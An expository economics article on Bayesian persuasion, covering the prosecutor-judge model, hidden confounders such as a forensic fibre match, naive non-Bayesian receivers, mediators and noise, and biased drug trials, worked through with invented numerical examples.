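# Bayesian persuasion with hidden confounders and with receivers who do not update by Bayes' rule

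## The standard model: a prosecutor, a judge and Bayes' rule

Bayesian persuasion is a model in economic theory of how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what information the receiver will get. Both are unsure of the state, a fact on which their payoffs depend. The sender announces a signalling policy, which gives the probability of each message in each state. The receiver sees the message, uses the policy and Bayes' rule to update her belief about the state, and then takes the action she expects to be best for her. Most later work starts from the version of the model that Kamenica and Gentzkow presented in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

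The receiver in this model knows how often each state occurs and how each message is generated, and she combines the two without error using Bayes' rule. An actual receiver may differ from this in two ways. A variable hidden from both her and the sender may link the message to the state or to her response. She may also revise her belief by some rule other than Bayes'. To judge how much either departure matters, and to whom, we need to know what happens without it.

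### The best policy for the prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example has a prosecutor as sender and a judge as receiver. Both start with the same prior (the belief before any message), a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 otherwise, so she convicts when her posterior (the belief after the message) puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers.

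The prosecutor's policy is his choice of investigation, which includes whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. By law, he must report the result in full. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. He can get more convictions than this with an investigation that reveals only part of the truth.

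Suppose the investigation ends in one of two messages, incriminating or exonerating. Let *x* be the probability of the incriminating message when the defendant is guilty, and *y* its probability when the defendant is innocent. By Bayes' rule the judge's posterior after the incriminating message is

0.3*x* / (0.3*x* + 0.7*y*),

which reaches 0.5 exactly when 0.3*x* ≥ 0.7*y*. The conviction rate is the denominator, 0.3*x* + 0.7*y*. Raising *x* increases that rate and loosens the constraint as well, so the prosecutor sets *x* = 1. He then raises *y* as far as the constraint permits, to 3/7. The conviction rate comes to 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

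The 3/7 also follows from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a message is in one state than in another. The incriminating message is 7/3 times more probable under guilt than under innocence, which is just enough to turn prior odds of 7 to 3 against guilt into even odds. A higher ratio would mean fewer convictions for the prosecutor.

For every hundred defendants the three policies give these results:

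| Policy | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best policy | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60% of defendants. She makes no mistake in doing so, but she is no better off than a judge who never hears any evidence, since both decide correctly 70% of the time. When she sees the exonerating message, she acquits, as she would have done without it. She sees the incriminating message for 60 of every 100 defendants, and 30 of those 60 are guilty, so she would be right about 30 of them whether she convicted or acquitted them all. The prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation, and the 30 innocent people she convicts are worse off.

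The judge is no worse off either. A judge who knows the prior and the policy can always ignore the message and acquit, so no policy can push her average accuracy below 70%. Kamenica and Gentzkow end their paper by noting that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, that suggests limits to the receivers' rationality.

### Commitment

The prosecutor's problem above had a single constraint, that the judge be willing to convict. This is because he can commit. He fixes *x* and *y* before he learns anything, and he cannot go back on them afterwards. Without commitment there is a further condition. Write *a*(*m*) for the judge's action after message *m* and *v* for the prosecutor's payoff from it. Then for any message *m* that he actually sends, and any other message *m*′ that he could send instead,

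*v*(*a*(*m*)) ≥ *v*(*a*(*m*′)).

The best policy fails this test. The exonerating message gives the prosecutor a payoff of 0 and the incriminating one gives him 1, so if he were free to choose the message, he would always send the incriminating one. The judge would foresee this, her posterior would stay at 0.3, and she would acquit.

Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, use the same example to separate the effects of commitment and randomisation. Without either, the prosecutor gets no convictions. If he can commit but must send one fixed message in each state, his best policy is to reveal the truth, which convicts 30% of defendants. He needs both to reach 60%, because the policy must randomly treat some innocent defendants differently from others. They prove that with finitely many states and actions, and for almost all preferences, commitment benefits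 the sender if and only if randomisation does.

The assumption that the sender can commit is realistic in some settings because the law imposes commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and to rules requiring medical researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. Where the sender can't commit, the model still gives an upper bound on how well the sender can do through any form of communication.

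### Bayes-plausibility and concavification

The search over *x* and *y* was easy because there were two states and two messages. Larger problems require a different method. Kamenica and Gentzkow choose the receiver's posteriors directly instead of working with messages.

Not every set of posteriors is possible. If the receiver uses Bayes' rule, her posteriors must average out to her prior. Write τ(μ) for the probability that she ends up with belief μ, and μ₀ for the prior. The condition is

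Σ τ(μ) × μ = μ₀,

and economists call a set of posteriors that meets it Bayes-plausible. Under the prosecutor's best policy the judge ends at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6, and indeed 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The condition alone is enough to show that 60% is the limit. Every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, so a conviction rate of *r* contributes at least 0.5*r* to the average. The average is 0.3, so *r* cannot exceed 0.6.

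The converse also holds, and it is what makes the method work: for any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors there is a policy that produces it. If message *m* is to produce the belief μₘ, its probability in state ω must be

π(*m* | ω) = μₘ(ω) × τ(μₘ) / μ₀(ω).

For the incriminating message, this gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 when the defendant is guilty and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 when the defendant is innocent, which is the same policy as before.

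It remains to choose among the plausible posteriors. Let *v̂*(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver holds belief μ. For the prosecutor this is a step, 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there upwards. By mixing posteriors the sender can reach any point that is an average of points on this graph. The best he can do at each prior is therefore

*V*(μ) = the largest *z* such that (μ, *z*) is an average of points on the graph of *v̂*,

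and *V* is the smallest concave function that lies on or above *v̂*. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the concave closure. The other common name, concavification, comes from Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games, which used very similar mathematics.

In the example, *V*(μ) = 2μ up to the threshold of μ = 0.5 and 1 after that, so *V*(0.3) = 0.6. With a prior of 0.1, the prosecutor could get convictions in 20% of cases. With a prior of 0.5 or more, he has nothing to gain, because the judge convicts without any information from him.

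The sender reveals nothing if *v̂* is concave and everything if it is convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist whose preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed target of his own. He commissions a fully revealing study if the weight on the socially best policy is above one half and no study if it is below, so he never commissions a slanted one. Yet industry-funded studies often seem slanted. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the audience is not fully rational, the lobbyist cannot commit, or the payoffs differ from those in the example.

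### What a confounder is

A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated without either causing the other. With *C* for the confounder, the diagram is

*X* ← *C* → *Y*

where each arrow runs from cause to effect. Take *C* to be air pressure, *X* the needle of a barometer and *Y* a storm. Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days, that the needle is right nine days in ten, and that a storm comes on nine in ten low-pressure days and one in ten of the others. After a low reading the chance of a storm is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, against 0.5 on an average day. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the chance stays at 0.5.

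So the same correlation is a sound basis for a forecast but a bad one for an intervention. A judge, like a forecaster, wants to know what is true, in her case whether the defendant is guilty. Evidence that is only correlated with guilt is good evidence for her if she knows how strong the correlation is. But someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know what the drug would cause.

VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, compare six candidate definitions of "confounder" and report that the literature on causal inference had settled on none. The traditional definition, a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, fails because adjusting for some such variables creates bias where there was none. They propose that a confounder is a member of a minimal set of variables that removes the confounding when controlled for. In the three-variable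 diagram, *C* is a confounder under both definitions.

A confounder is hidden if the party drawing the inference does not observe it, so the same confounder can be hidden from the sender but known to the receiver.

### What the standard model assumes

Five assumptions stand behind the 60% and the 70%.

The standard model assumes that the sender can condition his messages on the state itself. Kamenica and Gentzkow regard this as harmless, because one can always redefine the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run. But the judge cares about guilt rather than test results, so her payoffs must then account for how the two are related. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) drops the assumption in another way. Each of two sellers knows the quality of his own product and can send messages only about that quality.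 If the two qualities are correlated, a message about one product also shifts the buyer's belief about the other.

The receiver knows the joint distribution of all relevant variables. So the judge knows the prior and the probability of each message in each state. If other variables influence the evidence, she also knows how.

The judge in the example has no other source of information. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their method still works if she does have one, as long as the sender can average over what she might have learned. But she may no longer be indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicts. She also has a good reason to look for another source, since at a posterior of 0.5 even a little more evidence would raise her accuracy.

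The standard model assumes that the receiver applies Bayes' rule. There is a good deal of evidence that people often do not. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) cites findings from the laboratory and professional life. A common model of such a receiver uses a distortion function, a fixed map from the correct posterior to the belief she forms.

Finally, the sender knows how the receiver will respond. The best policy can fail if the sender is even slightly wrong about this. Suppose the true rate of guilt is 0.3 but the judge's own prior is 0.29. The incriminating message then raises her belief in guilt to only about 0.488, below the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she acquits everyone and the conviction rate drops from 60% to zero. If the prosecutor leaves some margin by sending the incriminating message for 40% of innocent defendants instead of 3/7, her belief rises to about 0.505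 and the conviction rate is still 58%.

*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) turns this caution into a general procedure for a sender who meets the same receiver many times. He chooses policies that would leave her indifferent between actions if she held a particular prior, then uses the action she takes to narrow down her actual prior. He then adjusts the policy so that a small remaining error does little damage. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows the rate of guilt, but the prosecutor has to infer it from data. His safest course is to plan for the lowest rate consistent with the data.

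### Where a hidden variable can enter

A hidden variable can sit behind the message and the state, so that whatever makes incriminating evidence more likely also makes guilt more likely. This need not trouble a Bayesian judge who knows the joint distribution. She averages over the values of *C* that she cannot see,

P(*m* | ω) = Σ P(*c* | ω) × P(*m* | ω, *c*),

and updates on the result as usual. The trouble starts if the sender cannot condition on guilt separately from *C*, or if the judge is naive, meaning that she updates on a wrong model of how the variables are related.

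A hidden confounder can also affect the receiver's other information. The judge may have heard about the case from a source that shares errors with the prosecutor's evidence, perhaps because both rely on one witness. How she should interpret the prosecutor's message then depends on what she has already heard, which the prosecutor does not know.

The hidden variable can also affect how the receiver updates. Venkatesh S., Bang and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Sequential Persuasion Process with Unobserved Confounding*, study a receiver whose type, meaning her caution or trust in the sender, shapes how she revises her belief. She knows her type, which never changes, but the sender sees only what she does. They call the type an unobserved confounder. In a single round, it fits the three-variable definition only loosely, because it influences nothing except her response and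 so is just a cause that the sender cannot see. The term fits better over several rounds, because the type influences every response she makes and, if the sender adjusts his policy to her early responses, it also influences the policy.

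## A prosecutor whose evidence shares a hidden cause with guilt

Suppose the police find carpet fibres on the defendant's coat, and a laboratory compares them with the carpet of the building where the crime took place. Whether they match does not depend directly on guilt. It depends on whether the defendant was in the building that night, and so, to a large extent, does guilt. Let *z* be 1 if he was there and 0 if he was not, and let *t* be the result of the comparison. The diagram is

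guilt ← *z* → *t*

and neither the prosecutor nor the judge observes *z*. The prosecutor commits to a rule for reporting *t*, and his messages can depend on nothing else.

Venkatesh S. and colleagues draw the standard model as a causal graph with an arrow from the state to the message, which the fibre case lacks. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) gives a more general form of the problem, in which sender and receiver each observe a signal that may be correlated with the state. Everyone knows the joint distribution, and the sender's messages depend only on his own signal. In the fibre case, the judge has no signal of her own.

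### What the prosecutor can still achieve

As before, a judge who knows the joint distribution averages over *z*. Once we fix *z*, the fibres carry no further news about guilt, so the probability of guilt after each result is

*p*(*t*) = Σ P(*z* | *t*) × P(guilty | *z*).

If she receives a message *m* and not the result itself, she averages once more, over the results that could lie behind the message:

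P(guilty | *m*) = Σ P(*t* | *m*) × *p*(*t*).

So every posterior is a weighted average of the values *p*(*t*) and must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. The posteriors still average to the prior, because the values *p*(*t*) do. Bayes-plausibility therefore still holds, but the prosecutor has fewer sets of posteriors to choose from.

The prosecutor can't gain from having to base his message on a test result instead of on guilt itself. If he sends *m* with probability σ(*m* | *t*) after result *t*, the probability of *m* in state ω is Σ P(*t* | ω) × σ(*m* | *t*). A prosecutor who could condition on guilt could choose these same probabilities, and many others. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the restricted sender's problem as a choice of how much to garble the information that is potentially available. Concavification works as before, but on a narrower range of beliefs. With only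 two possible results, he can produce any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors within that range. With three or more, he may not be able to, because an extreme result may be too rare for him to use as often as he would like.

### The forensic match in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The defendant was in the building with probability 0.4. He is guilty with probability 0.6 if he was there and 0.1 if he was not, since he may have helped from elsewhere. The fibres match with probability 0.9 if he was there and 0.1 if he was not. The prior probability of guilt is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, as in the standard example.

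A match occurs in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of cases. After a match, the probability that the defendant was there is 0.36 / 0.42, or 6/7, so

*p*(match) = 6/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.529.

The same calculation gives *p*(no match) ≈ 0.134. All the judge's possible posteriors lie between these two numbers.

Since 0.529 is just over the 0.5 she needs, the prosecutor has a little room to add non-matches. Suppose he sends the incriminating message after every match and after a share *q* of the non-matches. Of all defendants, 22.2% are guilty with a match and 7.8% are guilty without one, so her posterior after the incriminating message is

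(0.222 + 0.078*q*) / (0.42 + 0.58*q*),

which falls to 0.5 at *q* = 3/53, or about 5.7%. The conviction rate is then about 45.3%, against 60% for a prosecutor who can condition on guilt itself. On the graph of the prosecutor's payoff, the line that gives the concavification now starts at a belief of 0.134 instead of 0, and its height at the prior is (0.3 − 0.134) / (0.5 − 0.134) ≈ 0.453.

If the prosecutor could only run the test and report the result, he would convict 42% of defendants. *Experimental Persuasion* (Ball and Espín-Sánchez, 2021) studies the general problem, in which a sender picks an experiment from a restricted set. It solves the problem both for a sender who must report the outcome unchanged and for one who can commit to garbling it. In the fibre case, garbling adds only 3.3 percentage points to the conviction rate. Honestly disclosing the match convicts more people than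 honestly disclosing guilt, which would convict 30%, because the test already mixes innocent defendants with guilty ones, as the prosecutor would otherwise do himself.

The prosecutor depends heavily on the quality of the test. With match rates of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the posterior after a match would be only 0.464, so the judge would never convict, whatever the prosecutor did with the results.

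In the standard example the judge acquits only people she knows to be innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that if the sender's best policy leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that the action is right. In the fibre case the judge is certain only that there was no match, and about 13% of the people she acquits are guilty.

Her accuracy, though, is 70%, the same as in the standard example and the same as with no evidence at all. This follows from a more general result. Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, studies a regulator who caps how informative the sender's evidence can be, as the hidden cause does here. He proves that if the receiver has two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state, no cap changes the receiver's payoff, and a cap can only hurt the sender.

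The result depends on the conflict between the sender and the receiver. In another of Ichihashi's examples, there are three equally likely states. Acting gives the receiver 1, −1 and −1 in the three states and gives the sender 1, 1 and −1. Not acting gives both of them 0. An unrestricted sender recommends action in the first two states, which gives him 2/3 on average and the receiver 0. If he can learn only whether the first state holds, he can do no better than to recommend action in that state alone, because recommending it in the other two as well would add a gain in one and an equal loss in the other. Each of them then gets 1/3 on average. So a receiver can gain from a sender's ignorance, but only if their interests partly agree.

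### A judge who takes presence for guilt

If the judge knows the joint distribution, the hidden cause only weakens the evidence. Guilty defendants match 74% of the time and innocent ones about 28.3%, and she would behave the same way if the test responded directly to guilt at those rates.

Suppose an expert testifies that the fibres match for 90% of people who were in the building and 10% of people who were not, and a naive judge takes these to be the match rates of the guilty and the innocent. She gives a match a likelihood ratio of 9, when the correct ratio is about 2.6. A match alone raises her belief in guilt to 0.794.

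The prosecutor can exploit this by adding many more non-matches. By the naive judge's reckoning, the incriminating message has probability 0.9 + 0.1*q* if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 + 0.9*q* if he is innocent. She convicts as long as

0.3 × (0.9 + 0.1*q*) ≥ 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9*q*),

which holds up to *q* = 1/3. The prosecutor therefore sends the incriminating message after every match and a third of the non-matches, and convicts about 61.3%. That is slightly more than he could get from a Bayesian judge if he controlled evidence about guilt itself. The naive judge believes that the people she convicts are guilty with probability 0.5. The true figure is about 0.404.

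The naive judge's accuracy falls to about 58.3%, so she would do better to ignore the evidence and acquit everyone. This can't happen to a Bayesian judge. The naive judge's mistake harms her only because the prosecutor designs his policy around it. If he had to disclose every result, both judges would convict on a match and acquit otherwise, and both would be right 72.4% of the time.

The prosecutor needs to know that the judge makes this mistake. The aggressive policy, which adds a third of the non-matches, gets convictions in 61.3% of cases from a naive judge but none from a Bayesian one, while the cautious policy gets 45.3% from either. If he can't tell which kind of judge he faces, the aggressive policy yields more convictions on average only if the probability that she is naive exceeds 0.453 / 0.613, or about 74%.

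The naive judge could also discover her error without learning who was guilty. Her model implies that she will see the incriminating message in 56% of cases. Over a thousand cases, she would expect about 560 such messages but see about 613, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

### How the misreading looks from outside

The naive judge applies Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong model. Someone who saw only her beliefs might instead conclude that she has the right model but misapplies the rule, and in the fibre case her beliefs about guilt would not disprove this.

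To see why, take any message and let *x* be the correct posterior after it. With two possible results, *x* fixes the probability that there was a match, since

*x* = 0.134 + 0.394 × P(match | *m*).

That probability in turn fixes how much more often the prosecutor sends the message after a match than after a non-match. The naive judge uses only this ratio, together with her prior and her two wrong match rates. So her belief depends on the message only through *x*. Working through the algebra gives

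*D*(*x*) = (18*x* − 1.8) / (15 − 10*x*)

for *x* between 0.134 and 0.529. This is a distortion function, because it stays the same whatever policy the prosecutor chooses. It leaves a belief of 0.3 at 0.3, so an empty message has no effect on her. It turns 0.404 into 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.72, and it pushes beliefs below the prior further down. An observer would say that she overreacts to evidence.

The equivalence can fail when there are three possible results. Two messages can then have the same correct posterior even though one is sent only after the middle result and the other only after the highest or the lowest. A naive judge will usually respond to them differently, in which case no single function of *x* describes her responses.

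Bohren and Hauser (2024) study the general link between the two descriptions in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*. They pair an updating rule with the person's forecast of her own beliefs, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a wrong model of how signals arise to reproduce both. They also show that the rule and forecast together determine the model uniquely. The forecast matters in the fibre case too. The naive judge expects her beliefs to average 0.3, as any Bayesian does, but under the aggressive policy they average about 0.324. Someone who overreacts and knows it could have the same function *D* and forecast the 0.324 correctly. The two would reach the same verdicts, but only the naive judge would find the run of messages surprising.

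### If the judge learns the hidden cause

Suppose the judge learns from an independent source whether the defendant was in the building, and knows how presence relates to guilt. She then learns nothing more from the fibres, so the prosecutor can no longer influence her. She convicts everyone who was there, since their probability of guilt is 0.6, and acquits everyone else. The conviction rate is 40% and her accuracy is 78%.

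For every hundred defendants, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor can condition on guilt | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure of the match | 42 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 72.4 |
| Best policy, Bayesian judge | 45.3 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 70 |
| Best policy, naive judge | 61.3 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 58.3 |
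| Judge sees *z* | 40 | 16 | 6 | 78 |

The judge gains only because the information reaches her without passing through the prosecutor. If he could learn *z* and design messages about it, he would get convictions for everyone who was in the building and a sixth of those who were not. That comes to 50% of defendants, and the judge would be back at 70%. *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication* (Murra-Anton and Serrano, 2023) finds a similar pattern in a model with an intermediary between sender and receiver. Private information cannot raise the receiver's expected payoff if the sender communicates it. It can if the intermediary does, but only if the information scores above zero on a measure of accuracy that the paper proposes.

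### Mediators

In the fibre case, the evidence loses information before the prosecutor acts, whereas in several published models the loss occurs between sender and receiver.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022) place one or more mediators between the sender and the receiver. Each mediator has her own interest in what the receiver does. She sees the sender's policy and then chooses her own rule for passing on messages, which can blur the information she receives but can't add to it.

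With one mediator, the sender should choose posteriors that she has no wish to blur. If her payoff at belief *q* is *v*ₘ(*q*), the posteriors *q*ₖ must satisfy

Σ αₖ × *v*ₘ(*q*ₖ) ≥ *v*ₘ(Σ αₖ × *q*ₖ)

for all weights αₖ that sum to 1. The left side is what she gets by passing the messages on, and the right side is what she gets by merging them. The sender's best payoff is the concavification restricted to posteriors that pass this test, so a single mediator can never help him.

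If a court official can blur the standard prosecutor's messages before they reach the judge, how much she hurts the prosecutor depends on what she wants. If she wants correct verdicts, blurring never benefits her, so the prosecutor keeps his 60% conviction rate. If she wants acquittals, she merges all his messages into one, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3, and nobody is convicted.

A second mediator can restore some of the payoff the sender loses to the first. The first mediator may avoid blurring a message because the second would then blur it further and erase her gain. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which the sender does better with two mediators than with one, though the sender may need more messages than there are states.

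All this depends on the mediators seeing the sender's policy first. In Kosenko's model of mediated persuasion, which Arieli and colleagues compare with theirs, the sender and a single mediator choose at the same time. That model always has an equilibrium in which no information gets through, because the sender has no reason to send anything useful to a mediator who ignores it, and she loses nothing by ignoring a useless message. Kosenko's model is also harder to solve, and has been fully analyzed only for two states and two messages.

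### Noise

Noise acts like a mediator with no stake in the outcome. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, point out that noise can't give the sender a higher payoff than a perfect channel would, because a sender who can commit could always add the same noise himself. This argument fails without commitment, and Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that a small amount of noise can improve welfare when the sender is free to say anything.

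The argument compares a noisy channel only with a perfect one. When both channels are noisy, the sender can do better with the noisier one. In another variation on the standard case, the prosecutor can condition on guilt, but a clerk miscopies one report in ten, turning incriminating into exonerating or the reverse. At most 90% of guilty defendants reach the judge with an incriminating report, and she will convict at most one innocent person for each of them, so the prosecutor's best conviction rate is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 54%. If a second clerk then changes a random third of the exonerating reports into incriminating ones, and the prosecutor reports the truth, the judge gets an incriminating report about 93.3% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent, and convicts 56% of all defendants. The second clerk changes some of the miscopied reports on guilty defendants back to incriminating, which the prosecutor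 cannot do because he acts before the errors occur.

Tsakas and Tsakas (2021), in *Noisy persuasion*, work out when extra noise can help the sender. They explain that extra garbling may change the structure of the noise as well as its amount. In the example, the first clerk's errors are symmetric but the second's all go one way. In the 2018 version of the paper, they report that more noise cannot help the sender if the two channels have a similar basic structure. They also solve the prosecutor's problem for a symmetric noisy channel and find that his payoff rises with the number of messages available, so he prefers complicated reports to simple ones.

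A channel can also carry too few messages. Aybas and Turkel (2020), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, limit the sender to *k* messages and show that his best payoff comes from a version of concavification that averages at most *k* points. A prosecutor needs only two messages, so the limit doesn't hurt him if he has at least that many. Le Treust and Tomala consider a firm that has to present many projects in too little time. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad, and investors approve it only if they think it good with probability at least 7/8. With one message per project, the firm gets 4/7 of them approved, or about 57%. With only half as many messages as projects, it gets 2/7 approved if it ignores half of the projects, and 1/3 if it pairs them and sends one message about each pair. By grouping a very large number of projects together, it can approach 51.9%, which no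 policy can exceed.

### Influence and private knowledge

More control over the report can also hurt the sender. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model a sender who commissions a study and, with some probability, can influence what it reports. They show that raising this probability can benefit the receiver and can make the sender's payoff drop abruptly.

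Suppose the standard prosecutor gets to write the report himself with probability *k*, and the judge can't tell when he has. Whenever he writes it, he makes it incriminating. If *k* is at most 3/7, he can offset this by designing a stricter investigation for the remaining cases, so that 3/7 of innocent defendants still get an incriminating report overall and the conviction rate stays at 60%. Once *k* passes 3/7, more than 3/7 of innocent defendants get an incriminating report however strict the investigation is, and the conviction rate falls to zero.

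The prosecutor in the fibre case knows no more than the judge when he commits to his policy. If he had already seen the laboratory's result, his choice of policy would itself be evidence. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) studies a sender who privately observes a noisy signal of the state before choosing a public experiment. A sender with good news may choose a more informative experiment to distinguish herself from one with bad news, in which case the receiver benefits from the sender's private knowledge. Hedlund had earlier shown this for costless experiments when either the state or the private signal takes only two values.

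## A drug company that chooses which patients get the drug

Nobody chose the hidden cause in the fibre case. A drug company that runs its own trial can create one. If its doctors can tell which patients are likely to recover anyway, and give the drug mainly to them, the patients' health influences both treatment and recovery:

treatment ← health → recovery

The company knows about this confounder, but the regulator who reads the results does not observe it. Unlike the judge, she needs to know the drug's causal effect, because she decides whether other patients should get it.

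### A useless drug that seems to work

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of the patients are robust, and 80% of them recover. The other half are frail, and 40% of them recover. The drug does nothing. The company gives it to robust patients with probability 0.7 and to frail ones with probability 0.3, so 70% of the treated patients are robust but only 30% of the untreated. The recovery rates are

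treated: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%

untreated: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52%.

A regulator who assumes random assignment concludes that the drug raises the recovery rate by 16 percentage points. A regulator who knows the assignment rule and how much better robust patients do can calculate, without knowing which patients were robust, that the rule alone produces a gap of (0.7 − 0.3) × (80 − 40) = 16 points. She subtracts this gap and concludes that the drug has no effect.

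The naive regulator could catch her mistake if she knew that 60% of patients recover without the drug. Under random assignment, about 60% of the untreated group should have recovered, but only 52% did.

To compare the company with the prosecutor, suppose that 30% of its drugs raise every patient's chance of recovery by 16 percentage points and the rest do nothing. Nobody knows in advance which drugs work. The regulator approves a drug if she thinks the probability that it works is at least 0.5, and the trials are large enough that random error is negligible. Unbiased trials show a gap in recovery rates of 16 points for working drugs and none for useless ones, so she approves 30%. If the company biases every trial as above, the gaps become 32 and 16 points. A regulator who knows about the bias still approves 30%, but a naive one approves every drug.

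The company can get more approvals from a Bayesian regulator by biasing only a share *s* of its trials, if she knows *s* but can't tell which trials are biased. A gap of 16 points then comes either from a working drug in an honest trial or from a useless drug in a biased one. She approves as long as 0.3(1 − *s*) ≥ 0.7*s*, which holds up to *s* = 0.3. At that share, the approval rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. The company has to commit to *s*, because otherwise it would bias every trial and the approval rate would go back to 30%.

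### Three ways to bias a trial

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies a researcher who cannot commit and an evaluator who correctly anticipates what he will do. There are two sites with equally many patients. At each site, the drug raises every patient's outcome by the same amount, either 0 or 1. A patient's outcome without the drug, called his baseline, is also 0 or 1. In the version here, all these values are equally likely. The researcher treats one patient at one site, so the evaluator sees an outcome of 0, 1 or 2. The researcher wants approval whatever the drug's effect, while the evaluator approves it if she expects its average effect over the two sites to be at least a threshold *k*.

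He can use private information to bias the trial in three ways:

- Selective sampling: he knows whether the drug works at one of the sites. He holds the trial there if it does and at the other site if it doesn't.
- Selective assignment: he knows one patient's baseline. He treats that patient if it is 1 and somebody else if it is 0.
- Selective reporting: he runs the trial at both sites and reports the higher outcome.

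The table gives the evaluator's estimate of the average effect after each outcome, with the probability of the outcome in brackets.

| Trial | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 (25%) | 0.5 (50%) | 0.75 (25%) |
| Selective sampling | 0 (12.5%) | 0.5 (50%) | 0.667 (37.5%) |
| Selective assignment | 0.25 (12.5%) | 0.375 (50%) | 0.75 (37.5%) |
| Selective reporting | 0 (6.25%) | 0.375 (50%) | 0.714 (43.75%) |

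In every row the estimates average to 0.5, as Bayes-plausibility requires, but the researcher does change which outcomes are informative.

Under selective sampling, she can infer from an outcome of 0 that the drug fails at both sites, because he would have avoided a site where he knew it failed. An outcome of 2 is less informative than in an honest trial. She therefore gains if *k* is below 1/2, because she needs strong bad news to reject the drug, and loses if *k* is between 1/2 and 3/4. At *k* = 0.3, her expected payoff rises from 0.2125 to 0.2375. At *k* = 0.7, she would approve after a 2 in an honest trial but never approves under selective sampling, so both of them are worse off. The researcher would like to promise an honest trial, but he would be tempted to cheat if she believed him. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis.

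Selective assignment has nearly the opposite effect. An outcome of 1 now more often reflects the patient's good health, so the evaluator's estimate after seeing a 1 is lower. An outcome of 2 still proves that the drug works at that site, because no patient can reach 2 without it. It also happens more often, because a working drug produces a 2 only in a patient whose baseline is 1, and selection favors those patients. A demanding evaluator, with *k* between 5/12 and 3/4, gains from this, while one with *k* between 1/4 and 5/12 loses. At *k* = 0.6, the evaluator's payoff rises from 0.0375 to 0.05625, and the researcher's approval rate rises from 25% to 37.5%.

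So confounding can help the person it is meant to mislead, but this gain requires an outcome that only the drug can produce. The invented trial above has no such outcome, since patients can recover without the drug. A drug that adds 16 percentage points to the recovery rate makes recovery 1.4 times as likely in a frail patient (56% against 40%) but only 1.2 times as likely in a robust one (96% against 80%), so recovery is weaker evidence that the drug works when the patient is robust.

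Selective reporting mixes the two effects. The evaluator loses if *k* is between 1/3 and 2/5 or between 2/3 and 3/4, and gains at other values below 3/4.

In the honest version of this model, a control group doesn't help the evaluator, because she already knows how baselines are distributed. It does help under selective assignment. The researcher puts the less healthy patient in the control group, so if both patients score 1, the treated one would have done so without the drug. With the even odds used here, when the manipulation would otherwise lower the evaluator's payoff, the control group exactly cancels the loss.

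### The best of a larger pool

In later work, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that the highest results from a larger pool can be more or less informative to an evaluator than the same number of random results, depending on the shape of the distribution.

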